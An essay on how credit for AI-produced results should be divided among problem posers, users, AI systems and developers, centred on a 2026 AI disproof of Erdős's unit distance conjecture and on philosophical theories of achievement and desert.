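# Who deserves credit when an AI system finds a solution: the problem poser, the user, the system or its developers

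## How a solution comes out of an AI system, and who had a part in it

AI systems now prove open conjectures in mathematics, produce pictures and propose inventions. When a person does such a thing, others give them credit, which means attributing the success to them and thinking better of them for it. It is harder to tell who should get the credit when an AI system does it. Somebody first asked the question, somebody else put it to the system, a company built the system, and the system learned from texts by people who mostly never heard of it. People disagree about which of them deserve credit, and about whether the system itself can deserve any.

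The dispute is sharpest in mathematics, where one result from 2026 has an unusually detailed public record. On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

### The unit distance conjecture

A conjecture is a statement that a mathematician proposes as true without a proof. A proof is an argument that derives a statement, step by step, from facts mathematicians already accept. Erdős's conjecture, from 1946, concerns how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart when n points are arranged freely on a flat surface. In an example from Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, nine points in a row give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives twelve.

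Erdős found a better arrangement by shrinking the grid so that points one unit apart were several steps away from each other, many of them along diagonals. With a spacing of one fifth, each point well inside the grid has twelve others at distance one, because 25 equals both 0² + 5² and 3² + 4². A spacing of 1/√65 gives sixteen, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths*. With a well-chosen spacing for each n, the number of pairs at distance one grows like $n^{1+C/\log\log n}$, where C is a constant. Since log log n increases without limit, though extremely slowly, the exponent falls towards 1, and the number of pairs grows only a little faster than the number of points.

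Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. In 1946 he stated this as a bound of exactly the form above. Later he often used a weaker version, in which the exponent must tend to 1 but may do so at any rate. The upper bound he could prove was much larger, of order $n^{3/2}$. Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered it to $n^{4/3}$ in 1984, and nobody has improved the exponent since.

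OpenAI's model refuted both versions. For some fixed number δ greater than zero, and for infinitely many n, there are arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs.

### The problem and its keepers

Erdős first posed the problem and kept drawing attention to it. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to OpenAI's own, recounts that he returned to it many times in print, offered 300 dollars in 1982 for a proof or a disproof, and had raised the sum to 500 dollars by 1995.

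Thomas Bloom, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the companion paper, began gathering Erdős's scattered problems on a website in 2023, and where Erdős had been ambiguous he worked out the most sensible reading. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how AI companies then found the list a convenient test for their models. The unit distance problem is number 90 on the site. On 16 April 2026 Bloom included it in a blog post on the "Top 10 Erdős Problems", which he wrote partly to answer people who had concluded from some easy AI successes that all of Erdős's problems were trivial. He expected AI to make progress on a couple of the ten eventually, but did not expect it within about a month.

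### The model and the prompt

A language model is a program that writes text a small piece at a time, each time computing from the text so far which pieces are likely to come next. What it writes depends on a very large set of numbers, which developers set through training. They first run the model over an enormous body of human writing, called the training data, and adjust the numbers so that it predicts the next piece better. Later they give it tasks and adjust the numbers to make whatever led to good answers more likely. The model learns the rules of geometry from this practice and from the training data, which include huge amounts of published mathematics, without anyone writing the rules in by hand.

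The developers in this case are OpenAI and its staff. OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning at length, in a "chain of thought", before it answers. The company was testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems and had not trained it specifically for mathematics or targeted it at this problem. The announcement does not give the model's size, its training data or how many people built it.

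A model starts work when it receives a text called the prompt. The user is the person who gives it the problem and receives the output, and Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, names Lijie Chen of OpenAI in that role. But the wording of the prompt came from AI. OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, the paper with the proof, prints the prompt in full. The prompt defines the quantity in question, tells the model to resolve the 1946 conjecture completely, and specifies what would count as a proof or a disproof. It doesn't suggest a method or which answer to expect. It ends by ruling out partial progress, which OpenAI notes is not a judgement of its value, since any improvement on the exponent 4/3 would be a major advance.

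The lack of a hint matters. Soon after the announcement, Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, got the publicly available GPT-5.5 to disprove the conjecture too, but Understanding AI reports that the model had a small hint.

### How the proof came about

Alon and colleagues report that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot". Scientific American reports that the run took place about two weeks before the announcement and produced hundreds of pages of working. Arul Shankar, a number theorist among the nine, writes in the companion paper that most of the chain of thought consisted of attempts to build a counterexample, although nearly everyone in the field believed the conjecture was true. It moves fairly quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics and becomes methodical when the decisive one appears.

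That idea extends Erdős's grid. The points of his grid are the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The new proof replaces them with the integers of larger number systems, called number fields. These integers form a grid in 2f dimensions, where f can be as large as one likes. The argument then goes roughly as follows.

1. Fix a set of t ordinary prime numbers. In a suitable field each of them splits into f pairs of generalised prime factors, tf pairs in all. Taking one factor from each pair gives $2^{tf}$ different products.
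2. These products fall into at most $H^f$ classes, where H does not depend on f. So some class holds at least $(2^t/H)^f$ of them, and comparing the members of that class with each other yields as many different numbers of absolute value 1.
3. Adding such a number to a point of the high-dimensional grid moves the point's shadow on the plane by exactly one unit. If $2^t$ is larger than H, the supply of unit steps grows exponentially with f.
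4. Cut a bounded window out of the grid and project it onto the plane. The number of points, n, also grows at most exponentially with f. Each point therefore has, on average, at least a fixed power of n neighbours at distance one, and the total comes to $n^{1+\delta}$.

The hard part is finding fields with $2^t$ larger than H for ever larger f. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich published a theory in 1964 that gives an infinite tower of such fields.

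Will Sawin, another of the nine, explains in the companion paper why people had missed this. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to fix one number field and let the window grow. Every choice of field then gives Erdős's old bound again, so the calculation gives no reason to try a sequence of fields. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using varying fields of bounded degree, but did not find one. He had thought of letting the degree grow, which he calls "a very scary dynamic".

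After checking the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solve the problem with different amounts of computing. With the most computing, the internal model succeeds about half the time, according to Understanding AI, though that figure is for this one problem. Melanie Matchett Wood points out in the companion paper that readers learn nothing from a published success about the times an AI has offered a wrong proof.

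Other AI solutions depend more heavily on software around the model. *Stellar Colosseum*, for example, runs a model in many rounds and carries partial results, objections and failed attempts from each round into the next. Its developers tried it on the unit distance problem with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and no internet access. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that the program reached the central architecture of OpenAI's solution after fifteen rounds. The developers already knew that the conjecture was false, so this is weaker evidence of discovery than the original run. It still shows why "the AI system" has to mean both the trained model and the software that runs, samples and grades its attempts.

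### Grading, checking, rewriting

The model's answer went first to a grader, an automatic filter that scores a system's attempts and keeps the promising ones. This filtering is one way the process differs from blind trial and error. OpenAI states that its researchers began to study the proof carefully only after this AI grading pipeline indicated high confidence in it.

Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney of OpenAI verified the argument. Staff also used AI in the first round of checking and rewriting; the companion paper mentions Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The company then consulted outsiders. Sellke and Sawhney asked Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who knew the Golod–Shafarevich theory, to look at the argument, and he writes that he was soon convinced.

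The original answer fills about three dense pages. The published paper, which OpenAI signed with only the company's name, is several times as long because people reorganised the proofs and added explanations and references. In the model's answer, the main tool is described as "standard", with a few classical names attached. In the edited paper, people traced the specific technique, making chosen primes split throughout an infinite tower, to work by Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna. Wood still found that the paper lacked proper acknowledgement of closely related earlier ideas. One such idea is the counting trick in step 2, which resembles an argument that Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used for another purpose.

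Outsiders can check the entire proof. The final answer is public word for word, but the chain of thought is public only in an abridged version. OpenAI is the source for everything before the human checking, including the claim that the process was fully automated. Gasarch (2026), in *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI*, notes that the AI critic Gary Marcus calls the proof AI-assisted rather than AI-generated. Gasarch suspects a continuum between the two, but sides with "AI-generated" because he trusts the companion paper. However, its authors received the result by email and did not watch the run, so they cannot confirm firsthand how the proof was produced.

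Computer programs such as Lean can also check proofs, verifying each step of a proof written in a formal language. *Erdos90*, published by the programmer plby, contains a Lean proof of the counterexample and a separate folder for the model's original argument. Lean verifies only that the formal statement follows from the axioms, and similar-looking statements can differ in strength. For example, *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false*, a Lean version of a one-page disproof by L. Alpöge, refutes the 1946 wording but does not establish the fixed gain δ.

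### What people added afterwards

The companion paper contains a shorter proof. The model had used many primes, but Sawin saw that one was enough, and Victor Wang suggested a simpler kind of tower. The nine authors also gave a value for the gain, δ, which the model had left unspecified. In their version it is about $6 \times 10^{-38}$. Bloom considers the original proof completely valid and says that people "significantly improved" it.

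Sawin then went through the argument alone and sharpened every step. He replaced the full ring of integers with a more flexible choice of grid, counted classes more efficiently, and relaxed the condition on how the primes split. This gave an exponent of 1.014114, in a paper about as long as OpenAI's. Others kept looking for better parameters, and *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) is part of that effort. The true exponent may still lie anywhere from the best known lower bound up to 4/3. Quanta Magazine reports that four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture, on sums and products.

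The candidates for credit, then, are these.

| Candidate | In this case | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Problem poser | Paul Erdős | Stated the question, guessed the answer (wrongly) and offered a prize; Bloom later catalogued the problem |
| User | Lijie Chen of OpenAI | Ran the model on the problem, with a prompt that an AI had written |
| AI system | OpenAI's internal model and the AI grader | Found the construction, wrote a complete proof and flagged it as probably correct |
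| Developers | OpenAI and its staff | Designed and trained the model and tested it on Erdős problems |
| Authors of earlier work | Golod and Shafarevich; Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna; Ellenberg and Venkatesh; many others | Created the number theory from which the proof is built |
| Those who check and explain | Sellke and Sawhney; the nine authors of the companion paper | Confirmed the proof, simplified it and set it in context; Sawin raised the exponent to 1.014 |

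## What it means to deserve credit

Having a part in a result is not enough to deserve credit for it. All the candidates in the unit distance case had a part, but so did the company that supplied the electricity. People who argue about credit often have different claims in mind: that someone caused the result, achieved it, is its author, owns it, was the first to find it, or must answer for it. When a mathematician works alone on a proof and publishes it, most of these claims are true of the same person. When an AI system does some of the work, they are more often true of different candidates, and an argument for one claim is easily mistaken for an argument for another.

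### Six claims that come apart

An achievement is a success that comes from the competence of the one who succeeds, so a person can cause a result without achieving it. In *Knowledge as Credit for True Belief*, the philosopher John Greco (2004) imagines the baseball player Ken Griffey Jr. tripping and falling as he runs for a ball, which bounces off his head and lands in his glove. Griffey has caught the ball, but nobody admires the catch as they would a diving catch, because this one was luck.

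Authorship is the formal status of whoever produced a work. Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay achieved the first ascent of Everest, but that did not make them authors. In many fields, senior authors guide a project and vouch for it but may not write any of the paper. *Authorship without writing* argues that people who use language models can, under specific conditions, be authors in much the same way. Authorship is also distinct from ownership, since a novelist who sells the copyright in a book is still its author.

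If two mathematicians independently prove the same theorem a year apart, both have achieved a proof, but only the first has priority. Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025) consider a stranger case, in which a researcher drafts a paper with ChatGPT and the text repeats an insight from an obscure 1975 paper that the researcher has never seen. The 1975 writer had the insight first, but the researcher has not copied from anyone in the usual sense. Earp and colleagues call this the "provenance problem".

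Someone can also be answerable for a result they did not achieve. In *Research after AI*, Pai considers a paper whose decisive construction came from an AI system. Pai argues that the human who submitted the paper is to blame if the proof is wrong, but that this doesn't settle who had the idea. According to Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which rules out AI tools as authors because the tools cannot take responsibility. Since this rule bases authorship on responsibility, it doesn't settle who achieved the result.

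*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes that credit should follow "causal intellectual contribution" rather than who wrote the final paper. An AI system would earn substantial credit if there were evidence that it supplied the essential idea, the decisive proof or experiment and the central interpretation, and that the discovery would probably not have happened without it. The last condition is not enough by itself, because something can be necessary for an achievement without deserving credit for it. Griffey would not have caught the ball without his head, but we credit him for the catch, not his head. The proposal therefore depends mostly on the word "intellectual", and it needs an account of what makes a contribution intellectual.

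The value of a result doesn't determine who deserves credit for it. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), which concerns AI-guided proofs in a branch of analysis, argues that a theorem's primary mathematical value should not depend on how people arrived at it, once they have responsibly verified the proof. That seems right, but the person who typed in the question could still deserve very little credit.

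### Success through competence

Ernest Sosa (2008), in *Knowing full well*, judges an archer's shot in three ways. The shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits the target because of that skill. Suppose a skilled archer shoots well, but a gust of wind pushes the arrow off course and a second gust happens to push it back, so it hits the bull's-eye. The shot is accurate and adroit but not apt, because its success did not come from the archer's skill.

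A shot can be excellent as a shot even if the target is not worth hitting, as when a murderer shoots a victim or a marksman hits a circle in the sand from far enough away. Sosa also distinguishes skill in shooting from skill in choosing what to shoot at. Archers in a competition must shoot when their turn comes, but a hunter also selects the target and weighs the risk of missing. A hunter can choose badly and shoot well, or the reverse. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Explanations* discusses Sosa's later work, in which achievement comes in degrees, partly for this reason. Picking a mathematical problem that is ready to be solved is also a different skill from solving it, and with AI the two skills may belong to different candidates for credit.

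Greco turns the same idea into a general theory, which he builds from Joel Feinberg's analysis of blame. A person deserves credit of some kind (athletic, moral or intellectual, say) for an action only if

- the action has value of that kind,
- the action can be ascribed to that person, and
- the person's relevant character, which includes their abilities, is an important necessary part of what brought the action about.

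Griffey's lucky catch meets the first two conditions and fails the third. Greco thinks knowledge works the same way. To know something is to believe the truth because of one's own intellectual abilities, and to say that someone knows is partly to give them credit for getting it right. He develops this view in *Knowledge and success from ability* (2009), which treats knowledge as one kind of success through ability.

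Greco adopts Feinberg's view that a cause is "important" in an explanation if it is abnormal or matters for people's purposes. Sparks explain a fire in most buildings but not in a welding shop, where sparks are normal. When crime fell in New York, the police pointed to good policing, the mayor to broader social policy, and the mayor's opponents to things like the national economy. Greco denies that the choice of cause is merely subjective, but he admits that philosophers do not fully understand how it works.

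That makes his theory difficult to apply to AI. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture in May 2026 was surprising because a machine had found it. As such results become routine, the natural explanation for why a particular conjecture was settled may be that somebody thought of trying it. Credit would then move from the machine to the user, although neither had become more or less competent. It seems better to ask how much the success depended on a candidate's ability, however ordinary that ability has become.

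### The visitor to Chicago

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues that Sosa and Greco are wrong to equate knowledge with creditable success. In her example, a man called Morris arrives at the train station in Chicago and asks the first adult he sees how to get to the Sears Tower. The passer-by, a lifelong resident, tells him that it is two blocks east. Morris believes this, and now he knows where the tower is. But he hardly deserves credit for being right, because the passer-by's familiarity with the city explains why his belief is true. If he had asked somebody who always confuses the tower with another building, he would have believed that person just as readily.

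Lackey turns this into a dilemma. If credit requires a lot of ability, Morris gets none, although he knows the way. If a little ability is enough, people who are right by luck get credit too, such as a driver who correctly identifies a barn without knowing that all the others in the area are fakes.

Greco replies that people can share credit. Morris can still deserve some when others also performed ably, provided that his own abilities were appropriately involved, and he does have some ability to tell good informants from bad ones. Sosa also allows partial credit, but only for contributing to the success itself. In Marshall's interview with him, *the virtue epistemologist*, he describes a beginner at archery whose hand an expert guides. The beginner may decide when to let go, and there would be no shot without him. But if the expert controls the aim and how far back the string goes, the beginner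 contributes nothing to the shot's success. Similarly, someone who accepts another person's word earns a share of the credit only by helping to make the belief correct, for example by listening carefully enough not to misunderstand.

Lackey doubts that such a share of the credit is worth much. Morris knows not to ask a toddler or a drunk, but this explains very little of why he is right about the tower. She also gives a mathematical example against partial credit. A student, Isabella, spends three days on a long proof. Her roommate secretly removes a negation sign after the first day and adds one elsewhere after the second. The two changes happen to cancel out, and Isabella reaches a true conclusion. Her skill contributed a great deal, so she deserves partial credit, but Lackey thinks she still doesn't know that the conclusion is true.

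The two sides disagree about knowledge, but both accept that Morris owes his success mostly to someone else's competence. Lackey's example depends on this, because if credit did not follow competence, there would be no reason to deny Morris credit. The example shows that a person can come to know something without deserving much credit for its discovery.

A user who receives a correct proof from an AI system may be in Morris's position. If the user can't follow the proof but has good reason to trust the system, they may know that the theorem is true, but finding the proof was not their success. Their part resembles the beginner's part in the shot, because sending the prompt starts the attempt but need not affect whether it succeeds.

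A user who checks every step has a stronger claim to credit, because they would have noticed an error. They deserve credit for verifying the theorem, though this is a different success from finding the proof. In a passage that Sosa quotes to Marshall, Aristotle similarly says that a person can produce something grammatical by chance or under someone else's supervision, but is proficient in grammar only if it comes from their own knowledge. If the user also steers the system towards the right idea, they deserve part of the credit for finding the proof, and their share grows with how much the success depended on their steering.

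Tiegue Vieira Rodrigues has applied Sosa's scheme to people who write with AI. He describes the author as an "apt curator", who shows skill in conversing with the system and in evaluating, integrating and structuring its output. Mollema (2026), in *The Apt Curation Model and the Need for More Conceptual Ethics*, praises the model, but wants people to consider what they need the concept of authorship for before they change it. The caution seems fair. Curating takes skill and can earn credit, but calling the curator an author may suggest that they also had the ideas.

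### Whose difficulty counts

Gwen Bradford (2016), summarising an analysis from her book on achievement in *Featured Philosop-her*, defines an achievement as a difficult process that competently causes its product. Tying her shoelaces is not an achievement for Bradford, but it is for Jim, who has only one arm and finds it very difficult. Reaching the summit of Everest is an achievement after a hard climb, but hardly one by helicopter. The process must also be competent, which excludes someone who struggles with a hopelessly confused idea of what they are doing. Competence need not make success likely, however. Bradford counts the development of penicillin as an achievement even though it involved a good deal of luck.

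Tying shoelaces is an achievement for Jim but not for Bradford, so the difficulty that counts is the difficulty for the person who acts. Mathematicians had failed to settle Erdős's conjecture for eighty years, but that doesn't make settling it difficult for someone who gets the answer from a machine. A user who merely submits the problem resembles the passenger in the helicopter. The developers did something very difficult, but they produced the system, and they need a further argument to claim credit for each proof it produces.

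Whether the problem was difficult for the system depends on what difficulty is. If a difficult problem is one that takes a lot of work or that attempts often fail to solve, the length of the model's working and its failures in repeated runs suggest that this one was difficult for it. But Bradford argues that difficulty is valuable because people exercise their will extensively when they do difficult things, and a long calculation is no evidence that a language model has a will.

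Some philosophers instead measure difficulty by what average people find hard, which makes the disproof difficult whoever produces it. But average people also find it hard to reach the summit of Everest, and that doesn't make it an achievement for the helicopter passenger, so the standard has to apply to the method as well as the result. If no candidate used a difficult method, the result may be nobody's achievement, a situation some writers call an "achievement gap".

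Duede (2026), in *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity*, similarly distinguishes creative products from creative approaches. Using two cases from mathematics, Duede argues that computation can extend the creative use of a discipline's expertise, while certain approaches involving AI displace it. A creative product is therefore weak evidence that the person presenting it did anything creative.

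### A basis in the one who deserves it

Feinberg argued in 1970 that if someone deserves something, it must be because of a characteristic they have or something they have done. Philosophers call this the desert basis, and it varies with what the person deserves. In an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Feinberg, a student deserves a high grade because of what they wrote.

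This excludes several reasons people give for and against credit. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* warns that researchers who expect less recognition for work done with AI may hide the AI's part in it. That is a good reason for universities to reward such work, but the good effects of a reward cannot make anyone deserve it. Pai considers the idea that nobody credits the mathematics program Mathematica because it does not need a job. But deserving credit does not depend on needing it either, since a retired mathematician who has no use for a reputation can still deserve credit for a proof.

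Rules can also entitle people to things they don't deserve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore distinguishes desert from entitlement, which depends on social or legal institutions. Someone who met the terms of Erdős's prize by luck would have been entitled to the money but would not have deserved admiration.

It is less clear whether anything other than a person can have the right sort of basis. Sosa observes that people credit a bridge for withstanding a storm, or a puppet for moving smoothly, if the good performance comes from how it is built. But he thinks it would be quite a stretch to call either an agent. A thermostat has an aim in some sense, but unlike a human being, it does not act for reasons that motivate it. Crediting a bridge only identifies the source of a success. Greco describes a stronger kind of credit, in which the action also shows something good about the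 character of whoever performed it.

### When every discovery has outside causes

Pai raises the worry that nobody may deserve credit for a discovery. Newton's discoveries had causes outside his conscious control, including earlier mathematics, isolation during the plague and his own nervous system. Alexander Grothendieck's concepts, which reshaped algebraic geometry in the twentieth century, also emerged from a history he did not choose. Pai suggests that credit may always have been a matter of responsibility, recognition and the social organisation of knowledge, which is close to the view that authorship is a social convention.

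But neither Sosa nor Greco requires a person to be the ultimate source of a success to deserve credit for it. Greco requires only that the person's abilities be an important part of what caused it. He adds that luck in how someone gets into a situation doesn't cancel credit for what they do there. If a coincidence reminds a detective of some neglected evidence, the detective still gets credit for solving the crime. Credit depends on how the outside cause contributes. The books Newton read helped form his ability, and the plague gave him time to use it, but he made his discoveries through that ability. By contrast, the second gust of wind put the arrow on target independently of the archer's skill.

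If outside causes do not cancel Newton's credit, a model does not lose credit merely because developers trained it on human texts. Greco does think that one kind of outside help undermines credit, namely a "helpful demon" who interferes to bring the success about. Training that gives a model a general ability is more like teaching than like the demon's interference. A prompt that contains the decisive idea would be closer to that interference, so it counts in the model's favour that OpenAI's prompt suggested no method.

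There are then three questions to put to every candidate.

1. **Did they cause the result?** This means the result in dispute, and not something related to it, such as the system that found it or a later explanation of the proof.
2. **Did it come from their competence?** It helps to ask whether someone much less competent would have had the same success in their place.
3. **Could it reflect well on them?** There must be someone, or something, of which it makes sense to think better, and a reason for doing so in what they are or what they did.

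## The person who posed the problem

Someone who regards the machine that disproved the unit distance conjecture as a tool may conclude that the credit belongs to Erdős, who posed the problem. The argument goes like this:

1. The poser fixes what counts as a solution.
2. A tool has no aims, so it only carries out what someone asked of it.
3. Credit for a solution must go to some agent.
4. Therefore, when a tool finds the solution, the credit goes to the poser.

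As it stands, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the user, the developers and the mathematicians whose work the system learned from are agents too. The argument also needs the assumption that whoever sets a goal has the best claim to credit when a tool reaches it. This is sometimes right. For example, if a designer specifies every dimension of a metal part and a computer-controlled lathe cuts it, people credit the designer. The same reasoning would apply in mathematics only if a problem resembled the designer's drawing.

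### Setting the target

The person who poses a problem can determine what counts as solving it. Erdős's question, for example, determines what would refute his conjecture, whoever finds the refutation. But posers often leave part of that decision to others, as Erdős left Bloom to decide what his ambiguous problems meant. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for each of seven famous problems, keeps more control. Its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules*, which its directors approved in 2018, requires a paper to address the questions in the official description of the problem, and the institute alone decides whether the paper answers them completely. If a counterexample removes only a special case and the problem survives in a new form, its finder can get a small prize but not the million dollars.

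Setting the standard for success does not earn credit for meeting it. If it did, the institute would have a claim to its own prizes. The AI that wrote the prompt for the unit distance run would also have a claim to credit for the result, since the prompt specified what would count as a proof or a disproof.

Mathematicians often name a conjecture after its poser but credit the solver with the proof. Pierre de Fermat wrote in about 1637 that he had a proof of what is now Fermat's Last Theorem, but he left none, and Andrew Wiles got the credit for proving it in the 1990s. In 1936 Erdős and Pál Turán conjectured that every sufficiently dense set of whole numbers contains evenly spaced sequences of any finite length. Szemerédi proved this in 1975, and the result is now called Szemerédi's theorem. Erdős paid him 1,000 dollars for the proof, evidently regarding it as Szemerédi's achievement.

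Henri Poincaré's 1904 conjecture about the shape of three-dimensional spaces led to a dispute over credit. Grigori Perelman proved it, and the Clay institute awarded him its prize in 2010, but he declined. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), he objected that the institute had left out Richard Hamilton, whose work he considered important to his own. Perelman thought the credit had been divided unfairly, but he wanted to share it with someone who had helped to find the solution, and he did not complain on behalf of Poincaré, who had posed the problem.

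A defender of the poser can reply that these customs developed when every solver was a person. Perhaps the solver's claim used to outweigh the poser's, and the poser should get the credit when no person has solved the problem. Two of Erdős's problems can help test this argument. In *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI*, Gasarch compares the unit distance problem with another from the same 1946 paper, which asks for the smallest number of different distances that n points can have between them. Erdős showed that the answer lies between the orders of $\sqrt{n}$ and $n/\sqrt{\log n}$. In 2011 Larry Guth and Nets Katz raised the lower bound to order $n/\log n$, which almost settles the problem. Others had observed that the existing techniques could not get past roughly $n^{8/9}$, so Guth and Katz had to invent new ones.

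Erdős posed both problems and proved the first bounds for each. If he deserves no credit for what Guth and Katz proved, it is hard to see why he should deserve any for the disproof of 2026. Whatever he did to deserve credit, he did long before anyone knew what kind of solver there would be. A formula that divides a fixed total among human contributors would give him a larger share when the solver is a machine, even though he contributed no more.

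### Carrying out a request

A designer's drawing specifies where the lathe should cut. Erdős's question specifies what an answer must look like but not how to reach it, and OpenAI's prompt didn't suggest a method either. So even if the model has no aims, which is a separate dispute, nobody had asked it to try number fields of ever higher degree. It carried out the request only in producing the kind of answer the prompt called for.

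Erdős, who died in 1996, put his question to mathematicians, and it was OpenAI that gave it to a model. In September 2026 the company announced that its AI agents had solved one of the Clay institute's problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Daily Baltic reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours. Several mathematicians coordinated the agents but didn't contribute as experts on the subject, and the computing and electricity cost an estimated 10 million dollars or more. The people who had posed the problem supplied none of this. If credit passes from a tool to whoever made the request, it should go to the user or the company rather than the person who posed the problem.

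### The skill of asking

Posers have a better case if they claim credit for asking a good question, which is hard, rather than for the solution. In *The Creative Vision* (1976), the psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi distinguished problems that people are given from problems they have to discover. They watched 31 art students in Chicago choose from 27 objects, arrange them and draw a still life. Nobody told the students what to make of the objects, so each had to find a problem before solving it. Some quickly picked a few objects, while others handled many, looked at them closely and kept changing their minds as they drew. Judges rated the more exploratory students' drawings as more original, and several years later these students were, on average, more successful artists. Exploration was less strongly linked to craftsmanship, which suggests that finding a problem takes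 a different ability from carrying out a solution.

The study is small, and it measured how much the students explored rather than how good their questions were. Each student drew the still life they had arranged, so the study can't show how to divide credit when one person poses a problem and another solves it. But it supports the idea that problem finding is a skill people can deserve credit for.

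In mathematics, a question can be a success long before anyone answers it. Gasarch calls the distinct distances problem a great one because many papers made progress on it, each with new ideas. Erdős deserves credit for asking such a fruitful question, and he would deserve it even if Guth and Katz had failed. His other question drew many papers too, but they improved the bounds very little. A commenter on the blog Computational Complexity wondered whether Erdős posed his problems to get the solutions or to encourage new mathematical reasoning. If he wanted new reasoning, a quick answer from a machine might even hinder it.

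According to its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute chose its problems as a focus for a long effort to deepen human understanding, and expected progress on them to demand new structures and methods. The institute does not think the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 has ended this effort, and it now looks forward to "the struggle to establish a rigorous human understanding" of the result. Whatever mathematics that struggle produces can add to Bernhard Riemann's credit for asking a good question, because the hypothesis he proposed in 1859 will have prompted it, but it would not make the proof his.

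### One problem, two proofs

In a 2026 case, the poser, the user and the AI system had clearly separate roles. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer had been advertising two open problems since 2015. He had worked on them himself and suggested them to various people, but nobody gave him a solution. In *More on AI and math* he admits that he doesn't know how hard they are. When he tried ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on them, it made partial progress but solved neither.

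Then his colleague Ryan O'Donnell sent him a solution to the first problem, as Conitzer recounts in *Even more on AI and math*. O'Donnell is a theoretical computer scientist but does not work in that area. He had used the same model and suggested that it first try to prove NP-hardness. Roughly, a problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for solving it would also give efficient methods for a wide range of other problems that seem to have none. NP-hardness was one of the two likely answers to Conitzer's question, and O'Donnell thought the model was better at proofs of this kind. The model found a proof on the first try, after running for nearly an hour.

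The proof filled more than seven pages. Although this is Conitzer's own research area, he struggled to see the intuition behind it or to keep all the notation in his head. He and O'Donnell had the AI search for faults, partly by checking lots of examples, and it found none. Still unsatisfied, Conitzer decided it would be easier to prove the result himself than to understand the AI's proof. He did so in two pages, and his version proves something a bit stronger. He says it helped to know what the answer would be.

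Posing a problem doesn't seem to be enough to earn credit for its solution. When O'Donnell sent Conitzer the first proof, Conitzer could not properly follow it and had contributed only the question. He later earned credit for a proof by finding one, which he doubts he could have done without the time he had spent proving related results earlier in his life. He had also posed the second problem, which the model did not solve, so posing can't explain why the model solved only the first. O'Donnell's hint might explain why he succeeded where Conitzer had failed, but models don't give the same answer every time, and a couple of people's attempts are too few to tell.

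People who care about a problem don't always feel that its solution is theirs. Timothy Gowers, in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, recalls two occasions when GPT-5.6 Pro solved, in a single attempt, a problem that he liked very much and had thought hard about. With his approval, younger collaborators had prompted the model. He was quite pleased to see the problems solved, but also felt as though the rug had been pulled out from under his feet. He says he has often had a similar feeling when another mathematician solved a problem he was fond of.

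### When solvers offer to share

Human solvers sometimes offer posers more credit than custom requires. Gasarch imagines several such situations in *Odd Scenarios about Research Claims and Authorships* (Computational Complexity, 2026). In one, Alice has a conjecture and does some work on it. Two famous mathematicians, Bob and Carol, prove it and offer to make her a co-author. She declines because she wants people to know that Bob and Carol cared about her work, and she thinks, rightly or wrongly, that this is more impressive if she isn't an author. In another version, she declines because she doesn't really understand the final paper.

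In both versions Alice did some work beyond posing the conjecture, so the offer doesn't show that posing alone is enough for authorship. The Alice who doesn't understand the paper is in much the same position as Conitzer was with the seven-page proof. The Alice who wants people to notice Bob and Carol's interest sees posing as a separate honour, which co-authorship would hide.

Gasarch also describes an Alice who gives Bob and Carol an idea for a paper, becomes a co-author, and then finds that the idea is wrong. She asks them to take her name off the journal version, and when they refuse, she proofreads it very carefully to earn her place. A wrong idea may contribute nothing to a proof. Erdős guessed wrong about unit distances, but that weakens his claim to credit less, because a question can be good even if its poser expects the wrong answer.

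The person who posed a problem may get less credit when an AI system solves it than when a mathematician does. When famous mathematicians choose to work on a conjecture, it is a compliment to the person who posed it. When a company runs a model through a whole collection of open problems, as OpenAI did with Erdős's, its choice is much weaker evidence that any one of them is interesting.

### Credit that goes to nobody

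Good things can happen without anyone deserving credit for them. If a landslide exposes a rare fossil, nobody deserves credit for exposing it, and the palaeontologist who first asked whether such fossils existed doesn't get the credit by default. Much of the appeal of the poser's argument comes from assuming that someone must deserve the credit.

John Danaher and Sven Nyholm call one version of this an "achievement gap". Scripter (2024) explains in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* that they mean cases where people can no longer achieve something through their work that they once could. They judge an achievement by the value of what it produces, the person's causal contribution, the effort or sacrifice that person committed to it, and whether they acted voluntarily. They argue that automation tends to leave people with less valuable tasks, reduce the effort or sacrifice they need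 to succeed, and cut the causal connection between their work and the valuable result.

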